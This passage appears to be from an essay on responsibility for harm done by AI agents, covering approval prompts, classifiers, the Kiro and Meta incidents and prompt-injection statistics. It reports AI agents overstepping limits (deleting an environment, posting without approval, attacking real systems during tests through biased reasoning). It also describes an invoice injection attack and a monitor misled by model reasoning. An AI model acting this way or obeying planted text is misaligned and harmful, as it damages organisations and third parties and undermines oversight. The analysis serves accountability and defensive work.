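Clicking "approve" can still matter. Yan's prompts stated in plain language what the assistant would do and how much it would cost. A participant who approved the lounge pass knew what the assistant was buying and could have refused with one click. If the money had been real, that person would have had no good reason to blame the software. Professional life depends on such approvals, and a rule that excused every approver would remove much of the point of asking for them.

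An approval is good evidence of fault when all of the following conditions hold:

- **The prompt was accurate and complete enough.** It showed the recipient, the data and any important effect, and the harness then did exactly what the prompt described.
- **The employee could tell a good request from a bad one.** The employee had the relevant knowledge, or a quick way to check.
- **The workload left room for a decision.** The employer had not sent so many prompts, or set such deadlines, that nobody could have read them properly.
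- **Refusing worked and was affordable.** It stopped the action, and the employee had no reason to expect punishment for a reasonable refusal.

These conditions are matters of degree, and changing the invoice case slightly changes the judgement:

| Version of the case | What the approval shows about the clerk |
|---|---|
| A vague prompt, the 61st that day | Very little |
| A prompt naming a strange address and forty contracts, one of three that day, with time to ask a colleague | A serious lapse |
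| The same detailed prompt, but the 61st that day and close to a deadline | A smaller lapse, with part of the fault lying with whoever set the workload |
| A vague prompt, after a manager told the clerk to approve everything | Obedience to a bad instruction |
| No prompt, because the clerk had switched off the checks against a clear company rule | Fault in switching them off, whatever the agent then sent |

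The last version matters because so many Claude Code users skip checks. Someone who turns off protection makes one deliberate choice, usually with time to think, and that choice can deserve more criticism than approving a prompt while tired. But if the prompts were useless and managers knew that everyone bypassed them but nobody objected, the company didn't actually expect staff to follow its written rule.

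Some of these conditions are easy to meet, which partly answers the objection an employer might raise that they are so demanding that employees will always have an excuse. The vendor could have shown the address and the attachments with very little effort. The conditions also limit only when we can infer fault from approval. The clerk still has to give an honest account of what happened, and an employee who has noticed that the prompts are meaningless has good reason to tell someone.

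### When a classifier approves instead

Increasingly, agents act without anyone clicking to approve each action. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. If a classifier had allowed the message in the invoice case, the log would contain no approval by the clerk, and the manager's argument would have no basis.

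The vendor is the obvious candidate to answer for errors in how the classifier judges actions, because only the vendor can correct them for everyone. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared attacks that had worked, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, which no customer could have done. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's test attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

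The deployer makes other decisions. Customers can set which outside services Anthropic's classifier trusts, which actions it blocks and which exceptions it allows. An administrator who marks a public file-sharing site as trusted has in effect approved later transfers to it. The same questions apply to that administrator as to the clerk, about what the settings page made clear and how much time the job allowed.

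The employee's words also matter because the classifier uses them to judge what the user has authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to a command that overwrites the project's history. A company could make the same mistake after a leak by treating a loosely worded request as permission. The clerk's request for a reconciliation did not authorise sending contracts to a stranger.

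Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Someone who does so after seeing the action blocked has acted against a specific warning, which is far better evidence of a deliberate decision than one more click in a long series of approvals.

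Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible because the classifier misses some dangerous actions, but the advice alone doesn't make the user responsible. The company's own experiment shows that routine review provides little protection, so an employer that follows the advice needs to give reviewers enough information and time to check the changes properly. Tang and colleagues warn that if nobody assigns responsibility beforehand, it falls by default on end users, who are the least able to manage the risk. The deployer remains accountable to its suppliers whether a clerk or a classifier allowed the message.

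## Being held responsible without having control

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible for an outcome. The person must have had some control over it, and must have known what they were doing or been able to find out. The clerk in the invoice case had some control, because he or she could have stopped the message by refusing, but could not tell from the prompt what the message contained or where it was going.

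### How automation weakens both conditions

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this happens in industrial plants. Engineers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much of the work as they can. The operators keep the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Ironically, the more advanced the system is, the more may depend on the operators.

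Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, and handling a fault usually takes more skill than normal operation. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who steps in during an emergency has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Bainbridge also called it an impossible task to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people do. The operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

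The impossible task applies directly to the clerk, because the agent can read a month of invoices in minutes and the clerk can judge only whether "send reconciliation report" sounds reasonable. The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly, since the clerk faces too many prompts rather than too few events. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Similarly, a clerk who has only ever approved an agent's work may miss something odd that a predecessor who reconciled invoices by hand might have sensed.

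Her remedy may make the computer less efficient, because people can monitor its decisions in detail only if it makes them by methods and at a speed that people can follow. A company that buys an agent for its speed is unlikely to slow it down that much, so it should not count on detailed monitoring.

### The responsibility gap, many hands and the moral crumple zone

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn create cases in which nobody meets the two conditions. People have traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. If the machine learns, neither can predict its behaviour, even in principle, so blaming them would be unfair. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

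This argument is too quick, because someone who cannot predict an action may still know of the danger. Nobody could have predicted that the agent in the invoice case would collect those particular contracts. But David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had publicly called language models inherently confusable, so the administrator could have known that an agent reading strangers' invoices might follow instructions in one. The administrator could have chosen a narrow role for the agent without predicting what it would do. A true responsibility gap exists only when nobody could reasonably have expected or guarded against that kind of harm.

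In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He proposed judging each official by what that person did and knew. In the invoice case, the manager, the administrator, the vendor and the clerk could each blame the other three. Each person's lapse may look minor by itself, but their causal contributions need not be small, since the broad role and the approval each scored 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

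In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) describes how the wrong person can be blamed for a system's failures. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person acting as a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's original cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Two maintenance workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened, also as designed, but it jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from another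 tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that this story leaves out the designers of the control room and the managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. The operators acted on what their instruments showed, much as the clerk acted on a prompt without an address.

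Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly, while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer got the blame, according to Elish, because the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong and because months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the software by the time the press took notice. Her few well-known cases establish that crumple zones occur, but not how common they are.

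The three ideas describe different situations:

| Idea | Who had enough control and knowledge? | What goes wrong | A matching version of the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody | Blaming anyone would be unfair | Nobody had reason to expect that text in an invoice could redirect an agent |
| Many hands | Several people, each in part | No single lapse seems to account for the loss | The role was slightly too broad, the prompt slightly vague and the workload slightly too heavy |
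| Moral crumple zone | Mainly people other than the one blamed | The nearest operator takes the blame | The administrator could have prevented the leak, but the report names the clerk |

A single case can involve both many hands and a crumple zone. For example, a company that finds many small lapses may blame only the clerk because the clerk's name is in the log. Dividing duties more clearly helps when many hands are involved, but it can make a crumple zone worse if the company gives the clerk a duty never to approve a malicious message.

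### When every component works as designed

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain why investigators so often blame the operator. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book in which Ralph Nader rejected the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless drivers. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of model performance.

They argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including its managers, deadlines and incentives, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. A model's good test score therefore does not show that the system around it is safe. An investigator who looks for a broken part may also find none and be left with only the person to blame. In the invoice case, the harness asked for approval as designed and sent what the clerk had approved.

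Kroll and colleagues add that organisations often push difficult decisions down to operators and then treat bad outcomes as misuse. In one example, a medical chatbot recommends drugs that should not be taken together, and the nurse takes the blame for not catching the error. They contrast this with a 1915 factory safety principle that if safety depends on an operator's action, the machine should be built so that it cannot continue until the operator has performed it. A harness could follow the same principle by not sending anything until it has displayed the recipient and the attachments.

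Most of their evidence comes from disasters such as Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Because these cases were chosen for having ended badly, they cannot show how often the same pressures exist without causing a disaster. Their claim that using people as backups to automation is generally ineffective is also too broad when applied to AI agents. For most of the traps in Tang and colleagues' study of manipulative web pages, people who watched an agent avoided the trap more often than people working alone.

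### The Kiro incident at Amazon Web Services

In December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, was unavailable for a time after work involving Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon makes and sells. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, relying on four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon published a rebuttal. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* sets out much of what both sides said:

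| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used | A brief interruption to one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions |
| The agent's part | It chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | It was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" |
| Access | AWS gave the agent the same permissions as the engineer | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
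| Approval | No second person had to approve the changes, as one normally would | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Explanation | A senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable" | "User error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI |

The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an Amazon agent. Amazon said the claim that this outage had affected AWS was entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon's statement on the December incident neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

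Both accounts of the December incident involve permissions that were too broad, and they differ mainly over what to call the failure. "User error" suggests a slip by the engineer, but Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and did not say who had configured it. If the engineer did, the engineer had control over what Amazon identified as the cause. If somebody else did, and the engineer had no reason to know how much the role allowed, calling the failure "user error" makes the engineer a moral crumple zone. A spokesperson told The Stack that the permissions were broader "than expected", so somebody evidently did not know their extent.

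Amazon was the employer, deployer and vendor, so it had a commercial reason not to blame Kiro. Its explanation was still more useful than simply blaming human error, because it identified something the company could fix.

Amazon also argued that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The permissions would have allowed that, but the agent may still have made a difference. If the Financial Times is correct, an engineer with the same role might have fixed the problem without deleting the environment, in which case the agent's choice was also a cause. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is relevant to whether to use them, but does little to explain what caused this outage.

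Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder saw this as in tension with the claim that the problem was simply user error. The change shows that the company could require a second reviewer for everyone, which an individual engineer could not do. It doesn't prove that leaving out the safeguard earlier was careless, because people learn from accidents.

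### The agent's advice at Meta

In March 2026, an employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its answer publicly without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an employee then acted on the inaccurate advice, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that "no user data was mishandled".

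The Information, which broke the story using an internal incident report, described an agent that had acted without approval and so exposed the data. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question. He said that a footer and the employee's reply showed that the employee knew they were dealing with a bot. He added that the harm would not have happened had "the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

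Clayton's remark is a but-for test applied to one person. It is probably true, but it is equally true that the harm would not have happened if the agent had kept its answer private, as the engineer using it intended. Posting in a public forum is also an action, even if it changes no settings.

Not having "known better" normally excuses people unless they ought to have known. The engineer could see from the footer who had written the advice, but not that it was wrong, and people ask questions on a forum because they don't know the answer. Clayton's point about checks is stronger. Engineers can often test a change or ask a colleague before applying it, and this one knew that the advice came from software. The engineer therefore had more control and knowledge than the clerk in the invoice case, and may deserve some blame. That depends on what checks were available and whether colleagues normally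 made them, which Clayton did not explain.

Amazon described one of its own failures more fully that month, after a series of outages on its shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the company also said publicly that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". Amazon thus identified both a person's mistake and its own failure to contain it, whereas Clayton mentioned only the mistake. Amazon's internal account was less settled. The Financial Times reported that a document for a meeting about the outages had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting.

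### Who could have prevented the two incidents

Listing the possible changes gives a better picture of control than asking who acted last:

| Incident | Change | Who could have made it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | A role that could not delete the environment | Whoever managed access, possibly the engineer | Would have prevented the reported deletion |
| AWS | A second person's approval | AWS managers | Would have helped if the request made the deletion clear |
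| AWS | Closer supervision of Kiro | The engineer | Depends on what Kiro showed and asked |
| Meta | A harness that could not post without approval | The agent's designers | Would have kept the answer private unless the user chose to share it |
| Meta | Testing the advice first | The engineer who followed it | Would probably have exposed the error |
| Meta | An automatic check on changes that open restricted data | The owners of the data system | Would have caught bad advice from a person as well |

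Each engineer could have done something, but the organisation had more options and could have acted earlier. Its changes would also protect against mistakes by other engineers. Neither incident was a responsibility gap, because broad permissions and wrong answers from AI are familiar risks. Several people could have reduced those risks, so both incidents were cases of many hands. Both companies also emphasised a user's role in their public explanations, which creates some risk of a crumple zone, though Amazon reduced it by mentioning access controls.

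The Meta incident also shows that restricting an agent's permissions offers little protection when an employee with broader access carries out its suggestions. Nik Kairinos, head of an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent had needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output.

### What an attacker changes

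No attacker influenced either agent, so nobody intended either harm. The responsibility lay entirely with the people who had made, configured or used the systems. In the invoice case, much of the blame belongs to a criminal, and the company and its suppliers may be tempted to blame nobody else.

An attacker can also make a harmful request look routine, which makes it harder for a supervisor to catch. When an agent makes a mistake without being manipulated, nobody is disguising the request, so a request to delete a live environment may look as alarming as it is. Peer review is therefore a better safeguard against the reported Kiro deletion than against the leak in the invoice case, where a second clerk would have seen the same vague prompt.

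Rare weaknesses also matter more when someone is attacking the agent. A company may never see a failure that happens by accident once in ten thousand tasks, but an attacker who finds the input that causes it can send that input every day. This weakens the excuse that the agent had always worked before. The excuse is still fair for a clerk with no security training, but poor for an administrator, whose job includes deciding what the agent would be able to do if someone turned it against the company.

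### Whether supervisors accept responsibility with the job

An employer can object that people who agree to supervise a machine accept the duties of supervision, including the dull ones. US aviation rules make an aircraft's pilot in command directly responsible for its operation, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does. Pilots know this when they take command, and passengers benefit from having one person who is accountable for the flight.

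A pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2018 is a hard case for anyone who rejects this view. A self-driving Uber test car hit a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The safety driver's only job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, but video showed her glancing down at her lap just before the collision. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide.

The driver had accepted the duty that she appears to have neglected, so she had some responsibility. But Elish points out that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features were off whenever Uber's system was driving. Elish adds that the car would probably have stopped before hitting the pedestrian if those features had been on. The driver's duty to watch did not cancel the duties of the people who had turned off those features and then relied on someone to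 stay alert in a car that drove itself.

The purchasing clerk accepted much less. The job was to reconcile invoices, and the employer added the duty to supervise an agent when it introduced the software. Accepting a duty also counts for more when the employer provides the means to perform it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes performing an oversight role from merely holding it on paper. It argues that approving every action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing overall patterns catches some harms too late. Supervisors should therefore do much of their work beforehand, by setting the agent's rules and deciding when it must ask for help.

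Baum and colleagues argue that the person who does this must answer for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. In the invoice case, this describes the administrator and the deployer better than the clerk. Their example is the head of a research group who sets up her own email agent, so she both writes its rules and benefits from its work. Companies usually give those roles to different people. They should not combine them by having the clerk write the rules, because the participants in Yan's experiment who wrote their own rules were the least protected.

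### Whether removing blame removes care

Another objection is that people take less care when nothing they do can count against them. The drone study by Faas and colleagues gives this some support, because participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash and decided faster. If a company announced that nobody would be blamed for approving an agent's request, some employees would probably stop reading the requests.

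Kroll and colleagues recommend a "no blame" culture, in which organisations investigate failures to improve the system and don't treat blaming individuals as the main remedy. They also recommend keeping a clear record of who is accountable for each decision. Employees would still have to explain their approvals, and managers could still act on deliberate or reckless conduct.

Blaming the wrong person can also make people less careful. A company that blames every leak on whoever clicked last has less reason to narrow the agent's role or improve its prompts, and its administrators learn that no one will examine their choices. Asking the administrator to justify the agent's role is more likely to prevent the next leak than threatening the clerk.

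This reply doesn't excuse everyone who works with an agent. If the engineer at Meta knew that colleagues always tested such changes but skipped the test to save time, excusing that choice would teach others that testing was optional. The same applies to whoever allowed the agent to post without approval, if that person knew the risk and could easily have prevented it.

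## Whether a manipulated agent is a victim, a faulty product or a wrongdoer

In the invoice case, the agent collected confidential contracts and sent them to a stranger. It resembles an employee whom a fraudster has deceived, a product with a known defect, and a wrongdoer. The choice of comparison affects where an investigator looks. People blame the fraudster more than the employee, expect a manufacturer to answer for a defect, and expect a wrongdoer to answer personally.

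### The agent as a deceived employee

Most people would blame the forger of a convincing invoice more than the clerk who pays it. Kürtz bases his comparison between employees and agents on a model of employees' security behaviour drawn from psychological theories, management literature, informal conversations with experts and the published views of security chiefs.

The model starts with lasting influences, such as an employee's motivation, knowledge and role, and the company's culture. These shape the employee's attitude to security and, together with rules and norms, how the employee intends to behave. When an attack comes, skills, tiredness and time pressure affect how the employee assesses it. The employee's response also depends on how much freedom to act the job seems to allow. A clerk may therefore know about invoice fraud, intend to be careful and still pay a forged invoice at the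 end of a busy month.

Kürtz gives several of these influences a counterpart in an agent. The last column below adds who could change each one in the invoice case:

| Influence on an employee | Counterpart in an agent | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The system prompt, or standing instructions | The vendor and the deployer |
| Organisational culture | Alignment training, which shapes how the model tends to behave, or the other agents it works with | The developer, or the deployer for the other agents |
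| Usability of security measures | How easily the agent can read a source | Whoever sets up the company's files and systems |
| Guessing when knowledge runs out | Hallucination, or inventing a plausible answer | Mainly the developer |

On this view, an investigator would ask whether the standing instructions told the agent to take orders only from the clerk. The investigator would also ask whether the genuine purchase records were harder to read than the attacker's invoice, since Kürtz expects agents to favour whatever is easiest to read. Researchers could test that prediction by giving agents the same two sources and varying only how hard each is to read. Kürtz tested none of his parallels, so they can guide an investigation but are not evidence of why an agent failed.

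A manipulated agent also differs from a deceived employee in what the deception consists of. A clerk who pays a forged invoice has a false belief about who sent it. But a clerk who found a line on an invoice saying "collect the company's contracts and send them to this address" would be very unlikely to obey, even if the invoice were genuine, because suppliers don't give the clerk orders. The agent did obey such a line, and it may have done so without any false belief about the invoice, because it didn't reliably separate its user's instructions from other people's text.

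A deceived employee also has an excuse if a careful colleague would have fallen for the same trick. For an agent, the equivalent comparison is with other models and harnesses the company could have used. If most of them would have ignored the hidden text, the failure reflects badly on whoever built or chose this one. Calling the agent a victim can hide this, because companies control every influence on the agent in the table, whereas no employer designed the motives and habits an employee brings to the job.

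### The agent as a product with a known defect

Treating the agent as a defective product puts the focus on the developer and the vendor, but a company that deploys an agent it knows to be defective can also be expected to work around the defect. (Product liability, the law on who pays for defects, is a separate matter.) This view is hard to apply because a defective product normally differs from a sound one, and no language model is known to be completely secure against prompt injection. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks there may never be a complete fix. Failure rates vary between models, and between settings for the same model.

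*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including some against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

Even the lowest rate matters to a company that receives many attacks. If three hostile invoices arrived each week and each had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in a year would be:

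1 − 0.995^156 ≈ 54%

In practice, repeated attempts at an attack are not fully independent, as figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, so some targets evidently resisted every attempt. The model was the same in both settings, so calling it defective means little without specifying the job and the harness.

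An agent's failure rate also depends on how an attack reaches it. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly in the chat, but more often when they came through tools and outside content. If a vendor quotes only the first figure, a purchasing department learns little about how the agent would handle an invoice containing malicious instructions.

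The best recent results come from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The testers prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. A successful attack would, outside a test, have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data. In the results below, auto mode is the Claude Code setting in which a classifier reviews actions, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent:

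| Model and mode | Success rate | Successful attacks per 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review mode | 5.83% | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access mode | 19.03% | 137 |

Both the model and the harness affected the results. Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two thirds. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models had an average success rate of only 0.09% even in the mode that skips permission checks, which left few successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

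The risk may be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. When none of n independent attempts succeeds, statisticians take about 3/n as the highest success rate reasonably compatible with the result, which here is 0.4%. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not really independent. Counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 4% for attacks of the kind tested.

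The comparison between companies has other limits. Anthropic paid for the evaluation, and Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who adapted them to each newer model might succeed more often. The testers used their own browser connection, which left out safeguards built into Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser products. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review before the results appeared. In September, OpenAI described its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figures in the table do not reliably show which company is ahead now.

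Simon Willison (2026), who writes about the security of coding agents, accepted that auto mode was better than constant human approval but wanted more independent confirmation of the zero result. Later that month he shared a researcher's report of an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. The attack did not depend on the model obeying planted instructions, so a good score on injection tests doesn't mean that an agent is safe from manipulation in general.

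### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The NCSC's advice treats the weakness as permanent. David C tells designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call. He advises them to rely mainly on fixed, non-AI safeguards that restrict the agent's actions, and to distrust any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He also recommends logging failed actions, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack.

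The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists the advice's main recommendations as human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing, which means running the agent in a closed environment with limited outside connections. Formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

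The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-wrote, recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict limits on what passes between them. In the invoice case, one agent could read the suppliers' invoices and extract only the names, dates and amounts, with no access to the shared drive or to email. Ordinary software could then compare those figures with the purchase records. Hidden instructions might still produce a false amount, but they could not make the agent send anyone a contract. This largely answers the worry that an agent with only a supplier's privileges could not check an invoice against internal records.

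An agent's access matters even when an attack uses no hidden text. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company lets an agent install software updates and gives it broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider has no authority over the logs. A model that perfectly resists hidden text might make the same mistake, so the company should restrict the agent's access whichever model it buys.

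The product comparison is also incomplete, because it covers little of what the agent did once something looked wrong. A model that missed every warning sign and one that detected them and carried on would both count as defective, but they need different fixes.

### When an agent disregards the evidence

Anthropic faced that distinction in 2026 after its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find hidden information. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular. The prompts also did not say which systems were part of the exercise.

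In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. Following what it called a blameless approach, Anthropic planned its repairs as if it were responsible.

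In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew much of that diagnosis. It said it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. Its researchers had since rerun the models from chosen points in the record, changing the evidence to see whether the models' actions changed. They identified two faults in the models' conduct: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, or pursuing the task despite possible harm.

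The models behaved differently in the three incidents that Anthropic examined closely:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In reruns, clearer signs that the systems were real made it acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
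- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it continued much less often.
- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised its mistake and stopped, although in most reruns it carried on.

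Anthropic named the configuration error as the proximate cause and the models' conduct as a second failure. Both pass the but-for test. The models could not have reached anyone outside if the environment had been closed as intended, and the open connection would have remained a near miss if they had stopped when the evidence mounted. An investigator who finds a failure in either the design or the agent's conduct therefore still has to examine the other.

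The bad conduct also traced back to a human decision. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early versions of exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure at an impossible task, and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake based on imperfect information.

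A later experiment supports that view. In simulated tests, the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, while a version trained on more of these exercises averaged about 2.8. However, Anthropic found no single root cause, and it was investigating its own product. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

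In the invoice case, an attacker supplied the harmful goal, whereas these models were pursuing a task that Anthropic had set. But the agent's conduct could still be at fault. Suppose the agent wrote in its reasoning that the request for contracts came from an invoice and not from the clerk, then collected them anyway. Better detection of hidden text would not have been enough, because the agent had already detected the problem. If the record contains no such note, the agent may still have noticed, since models do not always write down everything that affects their output.

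### Whether psychological words hide the people responsible

Critics object to using words for people, such as "reckless", to describe software. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue that words such as "learning", "values", "trust" and "compliance" carry assumptions from psychology into the oversight of AI agents. One assumption is that whoever is accountable can understand how their actions affect others. They argue that an agent cannot be accountable in that sense. A company that assigns accountability to an agent therefore removes it rather than sharing it.

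They see this as the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person absorbs blame for a system. Here the system absorbs blame that belongs to people, and nobody is held responsible. They call the result "institutional responsibility laundering", whether or not the company intends it. Some people are willing to blame an AI system, as mock jurors have done.

Part of their remedy is to change terms, such as replacing "decision" with "output selection". They would also trace every such selection to a named human. They argue that nineteenth-century courts did something similar when they stopped looking for a mind inside a corporation and developed rules for holding it accountable. They also reject an agent's explanation of itself as independent evidence, because the same process produces both the action and the explanation.

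Anthropic reported in its assessment that one of its monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An agent's explanation could mislead an investigator who reads it first in the same way.

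The claim that psychological words make responsibility disappear has weaker support. Lasser-Chere and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis, and they acknowledge they can't show that different words would have changed Microsoft's decisions about its erratic Bing chatbot in 2023, their opening example. Two of them work at Redpanda, which has developed controls for agents, so they have a commercial interest in arguing for such controls.

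Anthropic's two reports are a partial counterexample. The September assessment called the models reckless, but it also identified the company's own training decision and gaps in its testing. The July report used an equally psychological word, "believed", to excuse the models. A report that stops at "the agent was reckless" does excuse everyone else, because it doesn't ask why the agent behaved that way or who could have changed it. The developer has something to correct when a report also states how often the agent continued, despite what evidence and after what training.

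Naming a human for every output can also put blame on someone who had little control. In the invoice case, the clerk is the easiest person to name because the clerk's name is already in the log. Lasser-Chere and colleagues want responsibility to rest with the people who configure the agent, which here means the administrator and the companies. Their rule would protect the clerk only if the company chose whom to name based on who had control.

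### What "do not blame the user" means for an agent

Security researchers object to blaming users partly because it is unfair. An employee who is wrongly blamed can lose their job and reputation. An agent has no career to lose, and its developer can retrain it, so an investigator has less reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

That difference rests on a disputed premise. Someone who thinks AI systems may have interests could say that a false finding, or retraining based on one, might wrong the agent as well. Lasser-Chere and colleagues take no position on machine consciousness and say their conclusions about accountability hold either way. Even if an agent can be wronged, it would not be wronged in the same way as an employee who loses a livelihood.

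A false finding about the agent can harm people in any case. If the company wrongly blames the model and leaves the broad role in place, the next invoice may expose the suppliers' contracts again. If it wrongly treats the agent as an innocent victim, it may keep using a model that ignores warnings. Anthropic's July report made the second mistake, and only further experiments corrected it.

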